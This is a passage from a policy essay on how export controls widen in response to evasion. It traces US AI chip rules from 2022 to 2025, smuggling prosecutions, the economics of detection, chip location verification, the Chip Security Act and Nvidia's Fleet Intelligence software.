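These controls did become stricter for a time. In 1996 the American company Silicon Graphics sold four computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory without a license. Congress responded in November 1997 with a broader rule. Exporters had to notify the government before shipping any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to these countries, and officials had to check on the machines after delivery.

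After that, technical progress did the most to undermine the limits. By 1999 ordinary business computers were approaching the 2,000 MTOPS level, and keeping that limit would have meant reporting and inspecting machines that companies sold in large numbers. The government raised the limits five times in less than three years, and the last limit for military buyers was 95 times the first.

Buyers could also connect several unrestricted computers to do the work of a restricted one. Partly for this reason, the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, concluded in December 2000 that controlling individual machines was ineffective. Neither method required anyone to break the rule, so there were few offenders to punish. Raising the limits amounted to repealing the controls on ordinary machines while keeping them on the most powerful ones.

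### Conditions that favor each outcome

Three cases are too few to test a theory, and they differ in many ways at once. They do suggest four conditions that matter.

Substitutes available abroad favor repeal, or at least a narrower rule. If a foreign company can supply the same product, stricter enforcement at home mainly moves the sale to that company, so people who would accept a strict rule for the sake of results have less reason to support it. This was a strong argument against the encryption controls, because a foreign program could be sent to a customer anywhere as a file. Foreign whisky was a weaker substitute during Prohibition, since smugglers had to carry it across a border where officials might stop them. Tightening is more likely to work if only one country and its allies can make the product.

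Who bears the burden of a stricter rule affects whether anyone organizes against it. The Jones Act seemed to burden few people in 1929 because its stated targets were rich bootleggers, but the burden on the public became harder to ignore as the prisons filled. Encryption controls hurt software companies, which had the money and the motive to lobby. When taxpayers pay for the results of risky behavior, legislators can become less willing to leave it alone. Rizzo and Whitman report that California legislators required motorcyclists to wear helmets from 1992 partly to save public money, since fewer than half of hospitalized riders had private insurance.

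Visible evasion makes a failing rule harder to tolerate, but it doesn't determine whether the rule is tightened or repealed. In the extended marijuana example, groups 2 and 5 will vote for either repeal or a strict ban because they can see people ignoring the light ban. If the evasion were hidden, they might leave the law as it was. During Prohibition, open defiance helped produce both the Jones Act and the repeal movement.

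Whether a tightened rule lasts depends largely on whether better enforcement is technically possible. The Jones Act raised the maximum prison term for a first offense from six months to five years, but a longer sentence does not help police find sellers or help crowded courts try them. By contrast, making car owners liable for red-light tickets solves the problem of disguised drivers. The encryption controls had no comparable fix, since officials could not find and recall every copy of a program. Checks on exported computers were a partial fix. An inspector could confirm that a large machine was still where the exporter had sent it, but could not easily tell whether a buyer elsewhere had linked ordinary ones together.

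## How controlled AI chips were diverted and how the rules widened, 2022 to January 2025

Buyers had gotten around the old computer limits by linking ordinary machines together, and the first US controls on AI chips were meant to prevent this. From October 2022, a company needed a license to send China a chip that was both very fast and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Training a large AI model takes thousands of chips working together, so slow links make even a fast chip less useful. But because the rule covered only chips that reached both limits, a manufacturer could avoid it by slowing the links without reducing the calculating speed.

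Nvidia did this with the A800 and the H800, versions of its A100 and H100 chips that it made for Chinese customers. The sales were legal, but the chips still gave Chinese developers much of what BIS had meant to deny them.

BIS had widened the controls in four main steps by the end of January 2025. The table lists each rule with the gap it addressed.

| Date | Gap in the earlier rules | Main change | Did BIS give evasion as a reason? |
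|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | No general limit on selling AI chips to China | Licenses for the fastest chips and some chipmaking equipment | No |
| January 2023 | Chips could reach China through Macau | The same controls for Macau | Yes, as a risk |
| October 2023 | Redesigned chips, and purchases through other countries and foreign subsidiaries | A test of performance density, licenses for more than 40 countries, a check on parent companies | Yes |
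| December 2024 | China could import memory and equipment to make its own chips | Controls on memory, more equipment and 140 more organizations | Only for some of the details |
| January 2025 | Many countries still needed no license | A worldwide license requirement | Not in its summary of the rule |

### The first reasons: weapons and surveillance

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) covered advanced chips, computers containing them, and certain chipmaking equipment. To explain the rule, the bureau cited possible uses in "weapons of mass destruction, military modernization, and human rights abuses" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022). It did not mention evasion, which is unsurprising for the first broad rule of its kind.

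BIS expected buyers to try to make purchases before the rule took effect. Companies later complained that BIS had given them too little time to prepare. BIS replied that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers acquire key equipment and stockpile parts for supercomputers.

Within about three months, the risk of diversion became an official reason for widening the controls. In January 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the same controls to Macau, citing its status as a special administrative region of China and the "potential risk of diversion" from there to the rest of China. BIS cited no case in which smugglers had used that route.

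### October 2023: redesigned chips and third countries

In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) based the next change partly on its continuing study of how well the 2022 controls worked. It had found that some chips outside the limits could train AI models nearly as well as the controlled ones. It also cited credible public reports that Chinese companies were buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centers outside China.

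BIS gave evasion as a reason for both main changes. It revised the technical limits "to prevent technical workarounds" and extended the list of countries to stop Chinese buyers from obtaining chips through "transshipment and diversion". Transshipment means sending goods through a third country on the way to their real destination.

The new technical limits dropped the link-speed test, which the A800 and H800 had been built to pass, and relied on total processing performance (TPP) and performance density. Performance density is a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimeters. The strictest controls covered any data center chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92.

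The density test makes it harder to avoid the controls by selling smaller chips. Suppose a chip has a TPP of 4,800 and an area of 800 square millimeters, which gives a density of 6. If a designer cuts it into three equal chips, each has a TPP of 1,600 but still a density of 6, so the strictest controls cover all three. Cutting it into four lowers the TPP of each to 1,200, and those controls no longer apply, but a buyer must then link four chips to match the original. The other way to avoid the strictest controls is to spread the same performance over more silicon, which makes each chip more expensive.

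BIS also created a lower tier for less powerful data center chips, such as those with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density between 1.6 and 5.92. An exporter could send these to China after notifying BIS and waiting 25 days for any objection. Nvidia then designed another chip for China, the H20, with a TPP just under 2,400 and a density low enough to fall outside this tier too. The new test had closed one gap, but designers can use any numerical limit as a target to stay below.

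The geographic change was broader. Mondaq, which publishes law firm briefings, counts 43 countries where the license requirement now effectively applied. By default, BIS would approve applications for most of the added countries and deny them for China and other countries under a US arms embargo. An honest buyer in one of the added countries could therefore usually get chips, but the seller had to apply for a license first.

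A second provision required sellers to get a license to supply these chips to a company anywhere in the world if its headquarters or ultimate parent was in China or another arms-embargoed country. BIS also asked cloud companies whether it should require them to check their customers' identities, an idea it took up again in later rules.

The October 2023 rule is the clearest case in this period where BIS linked a wider control to the evasion of a narrower one. But BIS also had other reasons for the rule. It called national security concerns "paramount", and it used the rule to simplify the calculations and exempt many chips not meant for data centers. The evasion better explains how BIS changed the controls than why it originally wanted them.

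### December 2024: the means to make chips

A member of Congress had passed on a constituent's warning that foreign producers, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap left by restricted American products. The December 2024 rules were largely an attempt to stop China from doing this with chips. According to the official statement quoted by Mondaq, they were meant to limit China's "ability to indigenize the production of advanced technologies". A Chinese company that makes its own chip isn't evading a limit on American sales, so this reason for the rules isn't an example of an enforcement-need slope. It is closer to Mises's milk example, where price caps spread to the farmers' inputs.

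The items BIS controlled included high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory chips that feed data to a processor very quickly. Most advanced AI chips need it. BIS justified this control by citing the military, surveillance and cyber uses of AI, again without mentioning evasion.

BIS also claimed authority over more chipmaking equipment made in other countries. US export rules normally cover a foreign product only if at least 25 percent of its content is American, or 10 percent for some destinations. For certain equipment used to make advanced chips, BIS generally removed this minimum, so any American content could make a foreign machine subject to US export rules.

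Some details of the package do address evasion. BIS published eight new warning signs for exporters, two of which concern possible diversion. In one, a distributor orders equipment that is normally customized for the final user, so the seller can't tell who will own the equipment. In the other, the customer's senior managers overlap with those of a company on the Entity List, the government's list of organizations that face special license requirements. BIS also added 140 organizations to that list, some of them for trying to get around earlier controls.

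### January 2025: a license for every country

The October 2023 list had left out Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, among other countries. Companies in those countries could generally buy controlled chips without a US license, unless their parent was in China or another embargoed country. Many of the smuggling cases that later became public involved Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand.

The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or AI Diffusion Rule, removed this difference. According to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025), it required a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips anywhere in the world, and it controlled the parameters of the most advanced AI models that developers had not released publicly. It also set security requirements for storing the chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues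 Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* cites the protection of national security and foreign policy interests in its summary as the reason for the rule. The bureau added elsewhere that the changes would "cultivate secure ecosystems for the responsible diffusion and use of AI". Neither statement mentions smuggling, although the Biden administration also promoted the rule as a way to thwart it. A rule that applies everywhere closes the route through unlisted countries, but it also serves the broader aim of deciding which countries can build large AI data centers.

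This rule was by far the widest control of the period, and it is a good example of a position B that burdens people who have done nothing wrong. BIS added exceptions and an approval scheme for trusted data centers to offset some of that burden. Most of the rule's requirements were due to apply from May 2025, but by then a new administration had told BIS not to enforce them.

### How many chips were smuggled

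The most widely repeated figure is 140,000 advanced chips smuggled into China in 2024. It appears in the Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era*, an opinion piece by Kit Conklin, an executive at the compliance company Exiger. Conklin adds that half of the AI chips shipped to Malaysia in May 2025 went on to China. He gives no method or range for either number, and his article argues for a bill to track chips, so there is reason to be cautious about both.

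A narrower Financial Times investigation found that, over three months, $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China through Southeast Asian ports, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. At that pace the trade would be worth $4 billion a year. Dividing that by 140,000 chips gives about $29,000 a chip, a plausible price for Nvidia's top models at the time. The two figures are therefore compatible, but they cover different periods, and their agreement doesn't show that either is right.

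According to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, the office of Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota cited reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks, each with transactions above $100 million. That implies a total of more than $800 million, over a period the office did not specify.

These numbers are consistent with smuggling worth billions of dollars a year, but they are too rough to show whether the October 2023 rule reduced it. Showing that would require estimates for 2023 and 2024 made in the same way.

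### The prosecutions

Court cases provide better evidence about particular shipments. The largest case became public in March 2026. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes charges against Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of an American company that builds servers around Nvidia chips, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. The department does not name the company, but press reports identify it as Super Micro Computer, which is based in California.

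Prosecutors allege that the three arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to order servers as if for its own use. The manufacturer often shipped them from the United States to its facilities in Taiwan and then delivered them to the buyer, which had them repackaged and sent on to China. False records named the buyer as the end user.

The buyer ordered about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion* gives that as the amount the defendants allegedly conspired to divert. The Justice Department's announcement gives a figure for servers reaching China only for a few weeks in April and May 2025, when at least $510 million worth allegedly went there. That alone is half of what the Financial Times found for the whole trade in three months.

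Prosecutors say that after the real servers had left, the defendants filled storage sites with thousands of non-working copies to fool the manufacturer's auditors. They allegedly used some of the same copies later to fool Commerce Department inspectors.

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang remains a fugitive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. The court had set Liaw's trial for November 2026, but Patel (2026) writes in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* that it has moved to March 2027.

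Super Micro is not a defendant and denies that it knew about the scheme. Tom's Hardware reports that investigators traced the servers to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, which denies receiving them. Authorities in Singapore and Taiwan have opened their own investigations. In November 2026, Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry complained that Super Micro had provided only limited cooperation, which the company disputes.

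An earlier and smaller case has gone further in court. In late 2025, Alan Hao Hsu of Missouri City, Texas, and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling. The local US attorney called this the first conviction in an AI diversion case, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu bought or tried to buy $160.8 million worth of Nvidia chips. Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* reports that prosecutors estimate about $50 million worth reached China. Agents therefore kept roughly two-thirds of the chips in this scheme from getting there, but that share doesn't account for schemes they haven't discovered.

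Other cases involve smaller sums or have produced only charges so far:

- In two cases related to Hsu's, prosecutors charged a New York man and an executive of a Virginia company, after agents had seized chips worth more than $30 million from warehouses in New Jersey.
- The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* announced charges in Florida against four people. A letter to the Commerce Secretary from Senator Cotton's office (2026) describes their route as running through Malaysia and Thailand.
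- The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* concerns three people who allegedly sought millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California company, to send to China through Thailand.

### Nvidia's denial

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said during a trip to Taiwan in 2025 that "there's no evidence of any AI chip diversion." Transformer concluded at the time that all the evidence suggested he was wrong. Singapore had already charged three men with fraud in a case that reportedly involved smuggled chips. Hsu and Sun have since pleaded guilty, so Huang's claim no longer holds as stated.

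A weaker claim, that diversion is too small to matter, is harder to dismiss, because a few billion dollars a year is a small part of Nvidia's sales. But a US official worried about China's military would compare the number of diverted chips with the number of advanced chips China could otherwise get, and by that measure 140,000 a year could be a lot.

Everyone who estimates the scale of the smuggling has an interest in the answer. Nvidia wants to keep selling chips abroad without new restrictions. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, worries that the smuggling his agency catches is "just the tip of the iceberg", but an enforcement agency that wants more money has a reason to think so. The guilty pleas are more reliable than these statements, though they show only the minimum amount smuggled.

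### Who looks for smuggled chips

BIS has few people to inspect exports abroad. Conklin writes that a single export-control officer covers all of Southeast Asia, the region through which prosecutors say most of these shipments passed. He also writes that officials have historically inspected less than 1 percent of all controlled goods for misuse after export, though BIS may well check chips more often.

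Inspections also have limits. The Super Micro indictment describes one in which an official met people who had prepared the building for the visit. More officers would allow more visits, but each visit would still depend on the officer being able to tell a working server from a copy. The American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* concludes that restricted chips keep reaching banned countries mainly because enforcers cannot track them at scale. Supporters of location tracking make the same argument.

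### What detection rate would make smuggling unprofitable

A smuggler who thinks only about money will smuggle chips when the premium a buyer in China pays is larger than the chance of being caught multiplied by everything a caught smuggler loses. Smuggling therefore stops being profitable once the chance of being caught reaches the premium divided by that loss.

Suppose a shipment of chips costs $10 million on the legal market and a buyer in China will pay 50 percent more, a premium invented for this example. A smuggler gains $5 million if the shipment gets through, but if caught loses the $10 million in chips and pays a $1 million fine, the maximum for one defendant in the cases related to Hsu's. Being caught therefore leaves the smuggler $16 million worse off than succeeding. Because 5 divided by 16 is about 31 percent, smuggling is profitable on average if the authorities catch less than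 about 31 percent of such shipments.

| Premium over the legal price | Gain if the shipment arrives | Loss if caught | Detection rate that removes the profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1 million | $12 million | 8% |
| 50% | $5 million | $16 million | 31% |
| 100% | $10 million | $21 million | 48% |

If the authorities caught only 1 percent of shipments, the loss from being caught would have to reach $500 million to cancel out a $5 million gain, and no realistic fine could raise it that high. The fine hardly matters in the example because most of the loss is the value of the chips, and it would matter even less for a shipment worth $500 million.

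Prison changes the result more, since the same defendant faces up to 20 years. If a smuggler would pay $20 million to avoid a prison sentence, the total loss in the 50 percent case rises to $36 million and the break-even rate falls to 14 percent. Prison also deters brokers who risk other people's money. Hsu financed his purchases with more than $50 million from companies and people with ties to China, so they would probably have borne much of the loss from a seizure.

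The calculation ignores that agents also find smugglers through bank records and informants, so the detection rate may be well above the inspection rate. It also ignores that one discovery can expose earlier shipments, which makes being caught worse for repeat smugglers. Still, the calculation suggests that harsher penalties won't achieve much while detection stays very low, which was also the problem with the Jones Act's longer sentences for bootleggers.

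### Paying informants

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate passed in May 2026 and sent to the House, is meant to raise the detection rate by paying people to report schemes they know about. Rounds, who introduced it, justified it by saying China continues to smuggle chips despite the existing controls. The bill explicitly responds to evasion, but it strengthens enforcement without restricting any new chips or buyers.

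BIS would have 120 days after the bill became law to open a secure website for reports. It would have to begin a formal investigation of any credible report within 60 days. An informant whose original information led to a successful case would receive 10 to 30 percent of the fines collected. The bill would also prohibit employers from dismissing or harassing employees who lawfully report violations.

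In the example above, raising detection from 1 percent to 10 percent would make smuggling unprofitable at a 10 percent premium, but not at a 50 percent premium. The number of tips the bill would bring in depends partly on whom an informant reports. A $1 million fine would earn the informant between $100,000 and $300,000, but only if the government could collect the fine. Prosecutors described Hao Global as a shell company with virtually no assets. An employee who reported their employer, if it were a large manufacturer or shipping company, would have a better chance of a reward because the company could pay the fine.

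## Tracking the location of exported chips

A reward for informants works only if someone who knows about a diversion reports it. Location verification would let officials check where exported chips are without a tip and, in most cases, without a visit. Most advocates favor a version that measures how long a chip takes to respond to a signal.

### How the timing works

Each check has four steps:

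1. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it, and sends back the result.
3. The server checks the signature to establish which chip has answered. The number is new each time, so nobody can pass by replaying an old answer.
4. The server converts the time between its message and the answer into a maximum distance.

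Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 km per millisecond. If a chip connected by fiber answers a server's request in 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds going each way, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. It is usually much closer, because cables rarely run straight and the equipment takes time to respond. But radio signals travel through air at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so someone with a dedicated radio link could in principle pass the same test from almost 1,500 km away.

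Suppose an exporter sold the chip to a data center in Kuala Lumpur, and a server there gets the chip's reply in 10 milliseconds. Shenzhen is about 2,500 km away, and a signal would need at least 25 milliseconds to go there and back by fiber, so the chip isn't in Shenzhen. It could still be in Singapore, about 300 km away. A reply within 1 millisecond would put the chip within 100 km of the server and rule out Singapore too. Checks in Hanoi would need a server that close to the chip, because the Chinese border is less than 200 km from the city.

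Someone cheating can delay the answer but can't make it travel faster. If a computer in Kuala Lumpur forwarded the question to a smuggled chip in Shenzhen, the extra journey would make the answer arrive measurably later. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) points out that deliberate delay would produce a suspiciously wide range of possible locations, perhaps the whole globe, which could alert regulators.

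*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, concludes that timing a chip's replies to servers can locate it precisely enough for export controls. Using several servers narrows the area, since the chip must be within range of all of them. GPS would be more precise, but its signals often can't get through a data center's walls and are easier to fake.

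IAPS expected a software version of location tracking to cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. But Transformer reports an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Even $12.5 million is only about the price of 430 chips, at the roughly $29,000 each that the smuggling figures imply. Regulators might not need to build the servers, since a demonstration with Nvidia's H100 chips used servers that Google rents out.

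### What a correct answer leaves open

A correct answer shows that something holding the chip's key was within a certain distance at a certain moment. It doesn't show who is using the chip or for what, so it can't detect remote access by a company in China. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, another think tank, told AI Frontiers that the system would reveal nothing about what the customer was doing. He meant to reassure people about privacy, but it also means that location checks can't enforce rules about how a chip is used.

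The key is another weak point. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, by Tee and Happel, warns that an adversary with physical access could extract it. A computer in Malaysia could then answer on behalf of a chip in China. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's key is directly on the chip, very small and difficult to remove. Extracting it would take highly specialized tools, which a government is more likely to have than a broker. Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by small differences in their hardware, which would be harder to copy than a key. Their method re-identified chips with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

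A chip that is switched off cannot respond to a location check. It might be broken, in storage, in a secure data center with no outside connection, or in a crate on its way to China. If honest buyers had 100,000 chips in use abroad and 2 percent missed a check for ordinary reasons, while smugglers held another 500 that were switched off, regulators would have 2,500 unresponsive chips to explain, only a fifth of them smuggled. The pattern of missed checks would help regulators identify the smuggled ones, because faults are scattered and smuggled chips tend to disappear together. If 500 chips from one shipment never came online, officials would have good reason to question the buyer.

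By then the buyer may be gone. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at IAPS, told Transformer that the shell companies smugglers use to import chips disappear once the chips are on their way to China. A missed check would therefore be more useful for identifying the brokers and suppliers behind a shipment than for recovering the chips. A deadline for each chip's first response would shorten the smugglers' head start.

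### Inspections and sworn statements

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares ways of locating chips by how verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable they are. It finds timed signals and physical inspections the most feasible, and recommends using the signals for routine checks and inspecting chips in person to follow up leads. It rates the signals as more robust than inventory software, video inspections or having owners mail in chips for examination.

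The table compares the two methods with sworn statements, in which a company declares where its chips are. The row on sworn statements is an inference from the smuggling cases, not a finding of the study.

| Method | What it can establish | How someone could defeat it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timed signals | A chip's key is within a certain distance of a server | Keep the chip silent, or extract its key | Low for each added chip |
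| Site inspection | Which machines are in the building that day | Move machines before the visit, or show copies | High, and rises with the number of sites |
| Sworn statement | What the company is willing to declare | Lie | Very low |

CSET's own summary says that signals are more cost-effective than physical inspections and scale better as companies deploy more chips. It calls the cost of location verification "feasible but non-trivial". Infobae, an Argentine news site relaying MIT Technology Review, reports more broadly that CSET found signals to be the cheapest option.

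Inspectors can test a random sample of chips instead of every one. If one chip in ten at a site is a copy, an inspector who tests 20 at random has an 88 percent chance of finding at least one copy, because the chance that all 20 are genuine is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12 percent. But the inspector has to choose the chips and test them properly. The defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly fooled inspectors with non-working servers, which would have failed a test that required them to sign a random number.

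Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill allows "periodic" inspections without requiring random ones, so a company might have time to move incriminating equipment before a visit. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the concern fits the indictment's account of people preparing a building for an official's visit.

Sworn statements are the least reliable of these methods because they depend on the honesty of the people under suspicion. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that false records already named the buyer as the end user. Swearing to a false record could increase the penalties for a company with assets and a reputation, but a shell company that plans to disappear has little to lose.

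US authorities have also hidden tracking devices in some server shipments that they thought buyers were likely to divert, according to SiliconANGLE's *US government placing trackers in AI server shipments* (2025), which relays a Reuters report. This method doesn't require a location feature in the chip or the owner's cooperation, but it suits individual investigations better than routine checks on every export.

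Whichever method regulators choose, someone has to know where each chip is supposed to be. CSET recommends making a single body responsible for this, even if a chip changes hands several times. To avoid conflicts of interest, it recommends that an independent organization certified by BIS run the servers. It also suggests letting companies try different methods before BIS decides whether to require one. CSET expects tracking to generate leads and raise smugglers' costs, but thinks the shortcomings of tracking have received too little attention.

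### The Chip Security Act from May 2025 to December 2026

Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas introduced the Chip Security Act on 9 May 2025. Six days later, two Republicans and two Democrats introduced a companion bill in the House. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the act would require advanced chips to include "chip security mechanisms" before export. These might be regular check-ins with a server, export certificates or software that authenticates the chip. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorized use. The original bill gave the government 180 days to put the tracking requirement into effect.

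In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called for exploring location verification. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that supporters cited recent smuggling charges and a congressional report that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had used restricted Nvidia chips.

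The committee's version was slower and more flexible than the original. In the text Rehman quotes, the Commerce Department would have up to a year to require a security mechanism on covered chips. The mechanism could be software, firmware (the built-in code that runs a chip), hardware or a physical measure such as an on-site audit. *The Chip Security Act*, published by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which is campaigning for the bill, presents audits as the option for data centers with no outside connection. The department would choose which methods to accept.

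The bill also limits the requirement to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day it becomes law. This means chipmakers don't have to redesign their products to comply, but it may keep regulators from requiring better methods that mature later, such as hardware fingerprints. A separate provision requires the Commerce Department to study further safeguards.

The bill could pass Congress as part of the annual defense bill. Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* explains that senators added a companion version to their defense bill through a manager's amendment, a package of changes that the defense bill's leaders offer together. On 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last lawmaker to approve including the act in the final defense package. Eastland reports that the act changed very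 little. As of 4 December, negotiators had not released the final text, and Congress still had to pass the package.

Eastland describes the expected requirement as a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism. If the final text keeps both options, a company could comply with inventory software, which CSET considers less robust than timed signals. The law might therefore not produce the system its supporters usually describe.

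### Whether the technology was ready

The bill's sponsors said in May 2025 that the technology already existed. Chip companies disputed this. In July, industry groups including the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked Congress for a full feasibility review before it legislated. In March 2026 the association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible."

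Nvidia seems to have been more confident in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 about technical discussions with the company's representatives. He said their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this." They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the account. Foster also said he had not asked why the company didn't adopt tracking voluntarily.

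Foster supports the bill, so he is not a neutral source, but his recollection fits what Nvidia was doing at the time. AI Frontiers reported in May 2025 that Nvidia had acknowledged it could develop a system to transmit limited data, including location. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that by December 2025 Nvidia had privately demonstrated software that estimated a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers.

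The two sides may have meant different things by "feasible". It is fairly easy to estimate which country a cooperative customer's chips are in. Petrie, a former firmware engineer at Intel, thinks Nvidia would need only a firmware update, and IAPS has estimated that a rollout could take as little as six months. Securing the system against an owner who is trying to cheat is harder, and major changes to a chip's design typically take two to three years. The association also represents other chip companies, whose products may not have the same features as Nvidia's.

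Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, argued that the bill was not a viable solution and might do more harm than good. Nvidia now offers basic location checks, which makes it harder to argue that such checks aren't viable. But the company has not shown that they work against organized smugglers.

### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia presented its Fleet Intelligence software in December 2025 as a tool for managing data centers. The software collects data on temperature, power use, faults and location, and displays it for the operator. The customer installs a program on its servers that sends this data to an Nvidia cloud service. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the program works with Nvidia's last three generations of chips and can cryptographically confirm that chips from the two newest generations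 are authentic.

At first, customers could choose whether to use Nvidia's monitoring software. Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that this made it a poor control on smuggling, because operators could decline to use it. As late as October 2026, when MIT Technology Review asked Nvidia about tracking, the company avoided the question and called the known diversion of chips insignificant.

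Nvidia changed its policy within weeks. In early November, Bloomberg reported that new cloud companies in Southeast Asia would have to use the software to become official partners. *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* (Tom's Hardware) explains that partners get preferred access to Nvidia's chips, which gave customers a reason to agree.

On 30 November, three days before its chief executive testified in the Senate, Nvidia extended the requirement to some other cloud companies outside the US, namely "neoclouds", which specialize in renting out AI computing power. Nvidia also promised to check customers' sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The company said Fleet Intelligence already covered more than 100,000 data center processors.

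That number measures how widely customers have adopted the software, not whether it catches smugglers. A broker who plans to send chips to China has no reason to install it, and a shell company can escape the requirement by not calling itself a cloud provider. Nvidia announced no enforcement procedures, penalties or start date, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

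The arrangement also differs from CSET's proposal by giving Nvidia a conflict of interest. Nvidia wants to sell to the customers it will be checking, and the data goes to its own servers. If a chip goes missing, Nvidia could lose a buyer or face questions about its own compliance. The Commerce Department's audits could reduce this conflict if its officials can test the data independently.

### A step toward remote control

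Tracking can show that a chip is in the wrong place, but it can't stop the chip from working. Infobae reports that Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 under which each advanced processor would need a license to operate and would have to verify that license before connecting. This differs from an export license, which a company obtains once, before shipping the chip.

Under the Chip Security Act, smugglers could avoid detection by keeping a diverted chip offline, where it would never respond to a landmark server but would remain fully useful to its new owner. If chips needed a valid license to operate, keeping one offline could make it worthless. The proposal would also expose honest customers to new risks, because a software fault, a failed license server or a dispute with Washington could stop a hospital's or a bank's computers.

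This could become an enforcement-need slope from tracking (position A) to the license to operate (position B). Lawmakers who dislike remote control might come to prefer it to a system that reports diverted chips but leaves them running. Tracking could also create a cost-lowering slope, since a license to operate could reuse the tracking system's signing keys, servers and records of where each chip belongs.

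Many people already associate tracking with remote shutdown. In the summer of 2025, China's cyber regulator summoned Nvidia over its H20 chip, claiming that US experts had revealed that the company's chips had location tracking and remote shutdown (quoted in Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). Nvidia replied that its chips contained no kill switches (ways to disable a device remotely) or backdoors (hidden ways into it), and argued against adding them. Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct* also treats tracking and remote shutdown as parts of one American plan.

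Checking a chip's location with a timed signal doesn't require access to the data the chip is processing or the ability to turn the chip off. Fleet Intelligence cannot disable chips either, according to Jacobs. Advocates compare location checks to features of ordinary phones, though this may not reassure everyone, because owners can also disable a stolen iPhone remotely. Critics compare them to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US government proposal to build official access into encrypted communications.

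The 2025 version of the bill includes a clause meant to settle the matter. Under the clause, as quoted by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the act may not be read as requiring a mechanism that could "hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which makes a device stop working outside a permitted area. The group claims that the act "explicitly forbids" such mechanisms, but the quoted words only keep the act from requiring them. Nvidia could still add a kill switch, and a later Congress could still require one. Volokh's suggested deal over traffic cameras has the same weakness.

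Even if Congress never goes from requiring location tracking to requiring remote control, foreign governments that expect it to may buy chips from Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival, although Transformer wrote in 2025 that Huawei was still far behind in quality and scale. If many did, the US would lose influence over the computing power that the tracking was meant to protect.

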